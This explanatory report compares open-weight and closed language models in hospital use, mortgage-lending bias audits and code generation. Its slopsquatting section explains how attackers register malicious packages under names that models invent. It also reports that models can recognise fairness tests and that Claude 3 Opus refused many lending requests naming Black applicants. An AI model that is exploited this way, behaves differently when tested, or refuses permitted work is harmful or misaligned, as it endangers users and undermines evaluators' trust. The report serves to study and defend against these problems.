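The first patient's privacy depends on where the server is, since an open-weight model can also run on someone else's. Temsah, Alhasan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek in Healthcare*, warned that DeepSeek's own online service could keep users' conversations, with no way for a hospital to opt out. Chinese law can also require the company to share data with the authorities, and security researchers had found an exposed DeepSeek database containing chat histories. A doctor who pasted the man's record into that service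 would expose it to these risks. Local hosting keeps the record off DeepSeek's servers but makes each hospital responsible for security, which Wong and colleagues say many lack the means to handle.

The summary might leave out the man's blood thinner. Such omissions are common in closed models too. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 left out clinically relevant information in 47% of the summaries, and only 33% were free of errors.

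If the first hospital does not log the mistake, probably nobody will. DeepSeek receives no reports from copies on other people's computers, and another hospital using the same model may never hear of the problem. The closed model's provider could spot a pattern across many customers, but only if its contracts let it examine their records. Barring the provider from keeping or reading records protects patients' privacy but makes such patterns harder to find. Even with full access, the provider would not know which drugs the man actually takes, so it would still need the doctor to report the error.

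The World Health Organization recommends that health systems monitor models continuously, report incidents and have a way to withdraw a model. Among the hospitals that Jiang and colleagues studied, only Fudan University Children's Hospital described a framework for monitoring DeepSeek's clinical advice, and it gave no details.

When a new version comes out, the first hospital can run both versions on its own past cases and keep the old one if the new one does worse. But it must do that work itself, and a hospital that had never updated would now be using a model almost two years old. The second hospital's provider tests the update before release, but probably not on that hospital's patients or forms. The provider also decides when to retire the old version, so the hospital may have to repeat its own tests on the provider's schedule.

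A hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own servers can try to repair a fault in the model by fine-tuning it or linking it to the pharmacy's records. A hospital that uses a closed model can also link it to those records and rewrite its instructions, and some providers sell fine-tuning, but only the provider can change the underlying model. A provider's repair also helps its other customers, while a repair to a hospital's own copy of DeepSeek helps others only if the hospital shares it.

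### What a hospital takes on with the weights

A local model requires expensive hardware. The full R1 has 671 billion weights, and Lv and colleagues estimate that running it costs at least two million yuan (about $280,000) a year. A version with 32 billion weights costs between 100,000 and 300,000 yuan. Of the six leading hospitals that named their version, five used the full model. In a second group of ten hospitals of different ranks, eight used only smaller versions. (One of the paper's authors works for Digital Health China Technologies, which develops medical systems based on DeepSeek.)

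The smaller versions are also different models from the full R1. DeepSeek made them by training other companies' models on R1's answers, using one of Alibaba's Qwen models for the 32-billion-parameter version and one of Meta's Llama models for the 70-billion-parameter version. A hospital that says it runs "DeepSeek" may therefore be running an adapted Qwen or Llama model, and a journal article about the full R1 is weak evidence of how well that model works. Jiang and colleagues found no information about the version for more than half of the 58 hospital systems in their review.

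Local tuning can make a model more useful. The First Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University worked with Digital Health China on a system for peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. The system combines DeepSeek with more than 60 years of the hospital's kidney research data. Fine-tuning can also make a model steadier, as it did in the triage experiment by Aljohani and colleagues.

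Fine-tuning can also do damage. Ye, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *DeepSeek in Healthcare*, cite research in which attackers fine-tuned DeepSeek models to give harmful answers. A hospital is more likely to cause harm by accident, for example by training a model on old notes that contain outdated treatments or prejudiced remarks about patients. Even harmless notes may make the model respond less cautiously, for instance to a suicidal patient. Once hospitals tune their copies differently, a safety test at one hospital no longer covers the others.

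### Accuracy compared with closed models

In early tests, R1 performed slightly worse than the best closed models or about as well. Ye and colleagues cite a comparison in which R1 answered 87.0% of questions on children's medicine correctly and OpenAI's o1 answered 92.8%. On 300 eye cases, R1 scored 82.0%, about the same as o1, and cost roughly one-fifteenth as much per query. Both comparisons date from early 2025, and newer models have replaced R1 and o1.

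Newer comparisons are scarce. In the *EQUITRIAGE* study, the closed Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.1 and the other two open-weight models, but its accuracy was still poor. Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on DeepSeek in medicine and describe its results as variable but often competitive with those of closed models. They caution that most of the studies are of low quality and used simulated cases.

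The better choice may depend on the task. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) covers models that turn clinical notes into structured data, such as a list of diagnoses with standard codes. It found that closed models were better at complex reasoning and at keeping to a strict format, which matters if another program must read the output. Open-weight models were cheaper and easier to audit, and hospitals could keep the notes on their own machines. The review recommends combining the two kinds.

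How doctors use a model's answers may also matter more than a few points of accuracy. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which a language model scored about 90% by itself, but physicians with access to it did not diagnose significantly better than those without. A hospital choosing between R1 and a closed model should therefore test its doctors with each model, as well as the models alone.

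### Is DeepSeek-R1 three times as biased as Claude?

In their medical survey, Ye and colleagues write that R1 is "reportedly three times more prone to bias than Claude-3 Opus", a closed model from Anthropic. In that context, the claim sounds like a finding about patients. They cite the editorial by Temsah and colleagues, but the figure does not appear there.

Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), published in the month of R1's release, describes attempts to make the models link qualities, emotions, jobs or objects with groups defined by religion, race, gender or health. The testers counted 83% of their attempts on R1 as successful, but the report does not give the number of prompts, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. Enkrypt AI sells security and compliance services for AI, so alarming results can help it find customers.

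According to the same report, R1 showed "similar bias" to GPT-4o and o1, which are both closed. If the threefold figure compares success rates, Claude 3 Opus gave biased answers to about 28% of the prompts, while the two OpenAI models were close to R1's 83%. In that case, Claude differed from OpenAI's closed models about as much as it differed from R1. This suggests that bias varies between developers, and it does not support the idea that open weights make a model more biased.

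Ye and colleagues also write that R1 is four times more likely than GPT-4o to spread misinformation. This appears to misstate a result from Enkrypt AI, which reported that R1 was four times more *toxic* than GPT-4o, meaning more likely to produce abusive language. Enkrypt AI listed invented facts and the reliability of information as "not tested".

The threefold figure shows only that in January 2025 one company found it easier to draw stereotypes out of R1 than out of Claude 3 Opus. The prompts were deliberately provocative and included no clinical cases. Whether a model repeats stereotypes on request may not predict whether it treats patients from different groups equally.

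There is little direct evidence on whether DeepSeek is fair in medical use. None of the hospitals in the review by Jiang and colleagues reported a fairness test. Six of the 27 published studies considered fairness, but four measured how easy the answers were to read. One compared DeepSeek's information on knee replacement for patients of different ages and genders and found no significant difference. Many hospitals want DeepSeek to suggest diagnoses and treatments. To check these suggestions for fairness, a hospital would need to run a counterfactual test on its own version.

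## Mortgage decisions: a test of racial bias in lending

Mortgage lending suits counterfactual tests well. An application consists mostly of numbers, and the decision is a yes or no and an interest rate. American lenders also report their applications to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, so researchers can test a language model on real applications instead of invented ones. One of the earliest such tests is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran the main experiments in April 2024, so the results describe models that are now more than two years old.

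### The experiment

Bowen and colleagues drew 1,000 applications for ordinary 30-year mortgages from the 2022 records. Each showed the applicant's income and state, the loan amount and the property's value. It also showed the loan as a share of the property's value and the applicant's debt payments as a share of income, two ratios that lenders use to judge risk. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers tried each application with scores of 640 (fair), 715 (about average) and 790 (very good). They also added a line stating that the applicant was Black or white, which made six versions of each application and 6,000 requests to the model in total. The model had to approve or refuse the loan and pick an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

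The main test used GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model from OpenAI. It approved 96% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also suggested interest rates that were 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Both gaps were wider for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, that difference in interest would cost the borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

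The researchers also translated the gaps into credit scores. In their data, 61 more points of credit score raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap was about as large as the effect of 120 points:

credit-score equivalent = (effect of race ÷ effect of 61 points) × 61 = (8.5 ÷ 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120

For interest rates, the equivalent was about 30 credit-score points. The average across all the models tested was about 52 points for approval and 22 for interest rates. This measure is easy to understand, but it can exaggerate the gap because it grows when credit scores have little effect on a model's answers. Claude 3 Sonnet's approval gap was only 1.1 percentage points, but this was equivalent to roughly 75 credit-score points because Sonnet approved nearly everyone regardless of their score.

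A real lender would not give the model an applicant's race. When the researchers replaced the race line with names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10. When they instead named a city with a large or small Black population, the interest gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant. Bowen and colleagues chose mortgage decisions as a test bed for other uses, such as customer service and financial advice, in which a model routinely receives names and addresses. They do not expect banks to let an off-the-shelf model decide on mortgages.

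### Eight models compared

The researchers repeated the main test on seven other models, including two open-weight Llama models from Meta. They accessed the Llama models through a hosting company, so they tested all eight models as hosted services.

| Model | Weights | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Extra interest for Black applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
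| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 version | Closed | 74% | 42% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | Closed | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4, 2023 version | Closed | 87% | 87% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 96% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Closed | 97% | 96% | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 84% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 99% | 99% | 0.24 |

The open-weight models look fairest on approvals only because they approved almost everyone, which left no room for a gap. A lender could not use such a model to make decisions. On interest rates, where every model could show a gap, Llama 3 70B did about as badly as Claude 3 Opus, and one open-weight model and one closed model had the smallest gaps. Knowing the developer would not have helped much in predicting bias either, since OpenAI's four models ranged from no approval gap to one of 32 points. Newer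 versions were not reliably better. The newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a smaller gap than the older one, but GPT-4 Turbo had a gap that the older GPT-4 did not.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about a quarter of the requests that described the applicant as Black, and almost none of those that described the applicant as white. Some refusals included the objection that race should play no part in a lending decision. The approval rates in the table exclude refusals. If a bank treated every refusal as a failure to approve, the rates would be 84% for white applicants and about 55% for Black applicants, so a safeguard against discrimination could have made the outcome more unequal.

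Bowen and colleagues also compared GPT-4 Turbo with human lenders, using 1,000 approved loans for which they had the borrowers' real credit scores. Without race in the prompt, the model's rates for Black and white borrowers did not differ significantly once the researchers controlled for credit score and the two risk ratios. With race in the prompt, the model's rates were 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for comparable white ones. The human lenders' rates showed no significant racial difference. Black borrowers also did not fall behind on payments significantly more often, which suggests that the model's higher rates did not reflect risk. However, that last comparison is imprecise, because the margin of error on the racial difference was around eight percentage points in each direction, while about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

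### Approval ratios and denial ratios

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants have equal files, and a model approves 900 of the white applicants and 800 of the Black ones. The model denies 100 more Black applicants than white ones. This gap looks modest as a ratio of approvals (800 ÷ 900, or 0.89), but the ratio of denials is 200 ÷ 100, or 2, which means the model turns down Black applicants twice as often.

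The choice of measure can decide whether a model passes a fairness test. A long-standing rule of thumb from American employment law treats a selection ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The model in the example would pass, but this test is very hard to fail when approval is common. A model that approved all 1,000 white applicants and 810 of 1,000 Black applicants would also pass, with a ratio of 0.81, even though everyone it refused was Black.

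The denial ratio is more sensitive than the approval ratio when denials are rare, sometimes too sensitive. If a model denies one of 1,000 white applicants and three of 1,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 3, but only two decisions differ and chance could easily explain them. GPT-4 Turbo's results give an approval ratio of about 0.91 and a denial ratio of about 3, so the choice of which to report can make the same gap look small or large. Reporting the number of applicants and both approval rates avoids this problem because readers can then calculate either ratio. Interest rates need a separate check, since Llama 3 70B had no approval gap but still gave Black applicants higher rates.

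The same arithmetic applies to human lenders. In 2023 they denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The approval rate for Black applicants was again 0.89 times the rate for white applicants, but the denial rate was 2.9 times as high. The two groups' applications were not equivalent, so neither ratio measures discrimination. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, found that differences in the risk factors recorded in the files explained most of the racial gap in denials. One or two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of that.

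### Later audits

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open-weight models on 197 simulated mortgage applications. When the models saw a full financial profile, all five charged Black applicants more, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points on average. When they saw only a credit score and the applicant's race, four still charged Black applicants more, but Command R (34 billion weights) charged them 0.97 points less, compared with 0.23 points more when it saw the full profile. An audit that uses simplified applications can therefore be wrong about even the direction of a model's bias.

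The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, tested models for gender bias by having them choose between a man and a woman in various situations and then swapping the gender labels. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) reports that most models picked the woman slightly more often when the decision was favourable, such as a loan approval. Bowen and colleagues had found no significant gender gap in mortgage decisions.

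Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models' lending decisions change with an applicant's neighbourhood, which many lenders' files include even when they omit race. They used 8,373 applications that real lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each model every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in refusal rates. It refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 34.0% when the same applications listed mostly white neighbourhoods.

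Mistral 7B refused both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little difference. But among applications that it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 2.56 for the white ones. It cited "other", the vaguest of the nine standard reasons, in 51.3% of the refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those for white neighbourhoods. Applicants refused for "other" do not learn what to fix or dispute, as they would from a specific reason such as "insufficient cash".

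The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on finance. Its average gap in refusals was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the general version. However, it cited the applicant's credit history as a reason for refusal more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. A lender that copied this reason into a letter would give the applicant a false explanation.

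The study appeared in November 2026, but its three general-purpose models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on one graphics chip. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that lenders are more likely to use larger or closed models. Their prompts also lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete file. There is still no good evidence on how the leading models of 2026 handle mortgages. Vohra and Ravikiran found that current models can often recognise a fairness test, which may make such evidence hard to get.

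### Telling the model to be fair

As a simple remedy, Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo. This eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law closed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

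The later audit casts doubt on this as a general solution. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions on each of four models, and none reduced the gap in all four. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Reminding Qwen2.5 7B of the law increased its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. It also made the model cite "other" more often for minority neighbourhoods and give fewer specific reasons. Some of this may be due to the prompt format, which differed from the one the models were trained on. Even so, the two studies give lenders reason to retest an instruction whenever they change models.

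### What a lender must show an American regulator

Most of a lender's legal duties are the same whether its model is open-weight or closed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender that explains a refusal must give the specific, principal reasons, and citing its internal policies is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the regulation was written for reasons that lenders write themselves, and that it is unclear how it applies when a model drafts them. They ask, for example, whether each reason must be traceable to something in the application.

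Fair-lending law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact is applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. The bureau had already stopped using it in supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents borrowers' interests, opposes the change. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that courts may still disagree with the bureau.

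Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* explains that liability for disparate impact continues under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. Mortgage lenders therefore still have reason to compare approval rates between groups. Disparate treatment is also a concern if a lender's model responds to race or to an obvious proxy for it. It is unclear how a regulator would prove intent from a language model's answers, unless the lender itself put race into the prompt.

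Regulators also expect banks to validate their models by checking that each model is sound, suits its task and produces reliable results in use. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing the main guidance, which dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers models bought from vendors but excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because the technology is new and changing quickly. The new guidance is unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

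Language models are still subject to supervision despite the omission. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises that banks' general duties of risk management and governance still apply to these models. Later in 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework covers model risk, outside vendors, testing and documentation. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

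Many mortgage lenders must also satisfy Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from them. Their AI rules, issued in December 2025 and April 2026, require lenders to document and oversee the systems they use. (The European Union regulates credit scoring separately, as a high-risk use of AI.)

### What a bank can check with and without the weights

Agarwal and colleagues report that 63% of mortgage lenders that used AI in 2024 relied on outside products. Such a lender may have no more access to the model than any other customer. The table compares this lender with a bank that runs an open-weight model itself.

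| Check | With the weights | Through a service |
|---|---|---|
| Change one detail of an application and compare the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Compare the reasons given with the file | Yes | Yes |
| Keep using the version that passed the test | As long as the bank likes | Until the provider changes or retires it |
| Get the same answers when repeating the test | Usually, on the same software and hardware | Not guaranteed |
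| See how close the model came to the opposite decision | Yes | Only if the provider returns probabilities |
| Examine or edit the model's internal activity | Yes | Not normally |
| Inspect the original training data | Rarely | Rarely |

The first two checks matter most for fair lending, and neither requires access to the model's weights. Bowen and colleagues ran their whole audit by sending requests to services, and a bank could do the same with its own past applications. It could also catch a false reason, such as a bad credit history that isn't in the file, by comparing the model's answer with the application.

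OpenAI does not promise identical answers even when a customer uses the settings meant to produce them, so Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment three months later. They found the same pattern, but a bank would have to keep checking. With a stored copy of an open-weight model, the bank could show an examiner the exact model used in a disputed decision. It would also need to keep the prompt and settings, because those can change the answer. In one of Cook and Kazinnik's tests, Mistral 7B's racial gap in interest rates was 0.14 percentage points when the prompt described the loan officer as white and 0.07 when it described the officer as Black.

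### Reducing bias by editing activations

Access to the weights also allows a kind of repair that customers of a closed service cannot normally attempt. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Cook and Kazinnik looked for the part of the activations that responds to race. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in one word, such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. They recorded the difference in activations for each pair, then calculated the single direction that best summarised the differences. This direction is called a control vector.

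The researchers used it in two ways. By measuring how strongly a text activated the direction, they could see what the model treated as a sign of race. The name of Howard University, a historically Black institution, produced a strong signal, while most other words in the application produced almost none. By adding or subtracting some of the vector while the model was working, they could also change its decisions:

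edited activations = original activations + strength × control vector

The edit doesn't change the model's weights, so a bank could adjust its strength or switch it off without retraining. Cook and Kazinnik tried a range of strengths and kept the one that left the smallest racial gap in interest rates.

The racial gap in the rates models gave mortgage applicants has been reduced, but only in tests on simulated applications. The average gap fell by about a third across models and trials. When the applications included full financial profiles and stated the applicant's race, it fell from 0.32 to 0.10 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.14 to 0.04 in Mistral 7B, but hardly changed in Llama 3.1 8B, where it was already small. In every test, some applicants still got a different rate because of their race. In one test, the number of affected applicants rose from 58 to 72 out of 197 even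 though the average gap shrank.

Cook and Kazinnik argue that such edits are safer than instructions, which may hide a bias without removing it. Their evidence is inconclusive because they chose the edit's strength using the same applications on which they measured the improvement, so the benefit could be smaller for new applicants. A bank would need to test the edit on a separate set of applications and check that the model still judged credit risk properly.

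The method also raises a legal problem. The researchers edited the activations for only one racial group at a time to bring its results closer to the other group's, sometimes changing white applicants' rates to match those of Black applicants. A bank using this method would have to know each applicant's race and process the application differently because of it, which could itself be disparate treatment. Applying the same edit to every applicant would avoid that problem, but it would be a different intervention and would need its own test.

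## Code assistants that invent software packages

Language models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and attackers can exploit this error.

A package is ready-made code for a job such as reading a PDF or drawing a chart. Python programmers download most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. The command `pip install`, followed by a name, fetches whatever package has that name on PyPI. Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, neither reviews first-time uploads, and installing a package can run its author's code on the user's computer.

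### From an invented name to an attack

A language model predicts a package name like any other text and does not look the name up unless it has a search tool. *Slopsquatting*, by the security vendor TrendAI, describes models joining familiar parts such as "graph" and "orm" into plausible names. Researchers call such an invented name a package hallucination.

An attacker can ask a popular model many programming questions, note which recommended packages do not exist, and publish malicious code under those names. A programmer who later asks a similar question may get the same recommendation, install the package and run the attacker's code. The attacker does not need to alter the model or contact the victim. Willison (2025) credits the developer Seth Larson with coining the name "slopsquatting" for this attack.

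The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed early on that people would install packages invented by language models. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that models answered several runs of Lanyado's questions with the name `huggingface-cli`, which did not exist on PyPI. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it drew 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 30,000 people probably followed a model's advice.

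### Sixteen models and 576,000 code samples

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) conducted the first large study of the problem, *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three closed models from OpenAI and 13 open-weight models, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and Llama 2 wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. They tested 14 models in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, which made 30 tests of 19,200 code samples each, 576,000 in total.

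Package names can be hard to identify from code because code usually refers to modules, the parts inside a package, and a module's name can differ from the package's. The researchers therefore looked for install commands in the answers, showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, and asked each model which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 10, 2024 list of all registered packages.

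This method misses any invented name that an attacker had already registered. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method, if applied carelessly, can also count real modules as invented, because modules that come with Python itself appear in no registry. In the paper's test of eight small models, this mistake would have raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. It is unclear how much it affected the 2024 study.

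Spracklen and colleagues measured the share of recommended names that did not exist:

invented-name rate = invented names ÷ all recommended names = 440,445 ÷ 2.23 million ≈ 19.7%

The average was 5.2% for the closed models and 21.7% for the open-weight ones. The table shows the closed models and some of the open-weight ones.

| Model | Weights | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 3.59% | 4.00% |
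| GPT-4 | Closed | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | Open | 13.63% | 27.45% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Open | 16.53% | 17.12% |
| WizardCoder 33B | Open | 14.31% | 14.93% |
| CodeLlama 7B | Open | 26.12% | 35.71% |
| CodeLlama 34B | Open | 21.15% | 34.57% |

Most invented names were not misspellings of real ones. Among the Python names, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the models had offered to Python programmers. Less than 0.2% were packages that had since disappeared from PyPI.

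To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs names that come up repeatedly. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Of all the invented names, 81% were produced by only one of the models.

### Remedies and their cost

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two of the open-weight models. The first was retrieval, in which they added the names of five real packages that seemed relevant, taken from a database, to the prompt. The second was self-refinement, in which they asked the model whether each package was valid and had it try again, up to five times, if the answer was no. They also fine-tuned both models on earlier answers after removing the invented names.

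| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Self-refinement hardly helped CodeLlama because the model tended to classify almost any package name as valid. Fine-tuning reduced invented packages the most, but it also made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek Coder's first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss that a company would be unlikely to accept. CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

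Retrieval does not change the model's weights, and its effect depends on the programming language. Djire and colleagues found that it lowered the average rate of invented packages by 10.7 percentage points in Python and by more than 20 in Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript it made seven of their eight models worse, and the average rate rose by 12.7 points. They suspect that the retrieval set-up for npm caused the increase. Because results vary this much, a team should test retrieval in its own language before relying on it.

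### Did openness cause the gap?

The 2024 study compared three models from OpenAI, a leading company, with 13 mostly small models from several developers. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but these three were almost certainly much larger than CodeLlama 7B. The researchers ran compressed copies of the open-weight models to save memory, though they expected this to have little effect. The models' ages probably mattered less, because all 16 came out within about a year of one another.

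Model size does not fully explain the differences either. DeepSeek Coder's largest version did much better than its smallest in JavaScript but slightly worse in Python. But in 2026, Djire and colleagues found that the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 points lower in all three model families where they tested two sizes. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which the rate depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

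Training also seems to affect how often a model invents packages. Spracklen and colleagues found that models which recommended a wider range of packages invented more of them, while the GPT models mostly kept to well-known ones. Fine-tuning brought DeepSeek Coder's rate below GPT-4 Turbo's, although its weights remained open. The fourfold gap between open and closed models therefore holds for the 16 models tested, but it is poor evidence that openness causes models to invent packages.

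### The same prompts on newer models

In April 2026, Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same prompts to five newer models, which produced 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Churilov first checked the package names against old package lists and published rates of invented names of 4.6% to 6.1%. A recheck against the live registries in November lowered every rate by about a fifth, mainly because the first count had counted correct module names as invented.

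| Model | Weights | Invented share of package names | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Closed | 5.02% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2 was in the middle of the closed models. Its rate per package name did not differ significantly from those of Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini came last by that measure and first by the other, partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. (Google provided free credit for the Gemini requests.)

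Churilov expects that smaller open-weight models may still invent package names at rates like those of 2024, and the results of Djire and colleagues fit that. They tested eight models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and the average rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for Qwen 1.5B. They asked the models for lists of packages in four languages, so their rates are not directly comparable with Churilov's. Still, a programmer who picks a model small enough for a laptop can expect more invented names than one who rents a large model, open-weight or closed.

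A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can also replace it with another, as it can with a closed model. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through DeepSeek's own interface, but some responses were labeled V4 Flash, a newer model. DeepSeek may have switched models during or shortly after the test. Using a downloaded copy would have ruled that out.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but made up 42% of the models' recommendations of invented names. An attacker who registers one of them could reach customers of four companies. The registries block some of these names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that, under its rules, only 41 names on an earlier, longer list could be registered.

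Few people seem to have registered packages under the invented names so far. Churilov's list of these names was accidentally public for six months, which allowed a comparison with unpublished names. About 1% of the names in each group gained a package in that time, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect of publishing the list. Churilov did not inspect most of these packages, but at least one contained malware, which npm removed. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found malware.

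### Security flaws in generated code

Code that uses only real packages can still be unsafe. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, cites an early test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by the assistant GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. The prompts targeted high-risk situations, so the rate in everyday work may be lower. In another study that Kadam cites, people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

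For current models, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, provide a broad comparison of both kinds. They tested 12 closed models from Google and OpenAI and 20 open-weight models from five Chinese developers. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 small tasks in five programming languages, for a total of 380,800 programs. One test checked whether the program did its job, and another attacked it with a hostile input. The prompts did not mention security. The researchers then calculated:

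security gap = share of programs that work − share that work and pass the security test

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working programs 94% of the time, but only about 66% of its programs both worked and passed the security test, a gap of 28 percentage points. Roughly three in ten of its working programs were therefore insecure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 13 points. These two closed models had the largest and smallest gaps among the newest flagship models, and all five open-weight models in that group fell in between.

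Santos de Moura and colleagues found a significant improvement in all five open-weight families they studied. An earlier study on the same tasks had found that the gap narrowed in newer GPT and Claude models but not in Llama. That result could suggest that open-weight models were falling behind, but Llama was the only open-weight family in the earlier study.

Nearly all the models shared some flaws, such as writing outside text into a log without removing the line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. However, the closed models improved at verifying cryptographic signatures, while the open-weight models showed no comparable gain. Several of the flaw categories contain only one or two tasks, so this difference may not hold more widely.

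Complete programs have security flaws too. Kadam cites BaxBench, a test of server programs, in which attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs. Kadam also found that code security rises with a model's general ability across 13 current models. Even the best models' code needs checking, since leading coding agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in a test based on real software projects.

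### Checks that work with any model

The simplest precaution is to look up a package in the registry before installing it. This catches names that nobody has registered, but not a registered package that is the wrong one or that an attacker uploaded. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDFs and gets the name `tabula`. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, last updated in 2012, but it formats text tables and doesn't handle PDFs. The right package is `tabula-py`.

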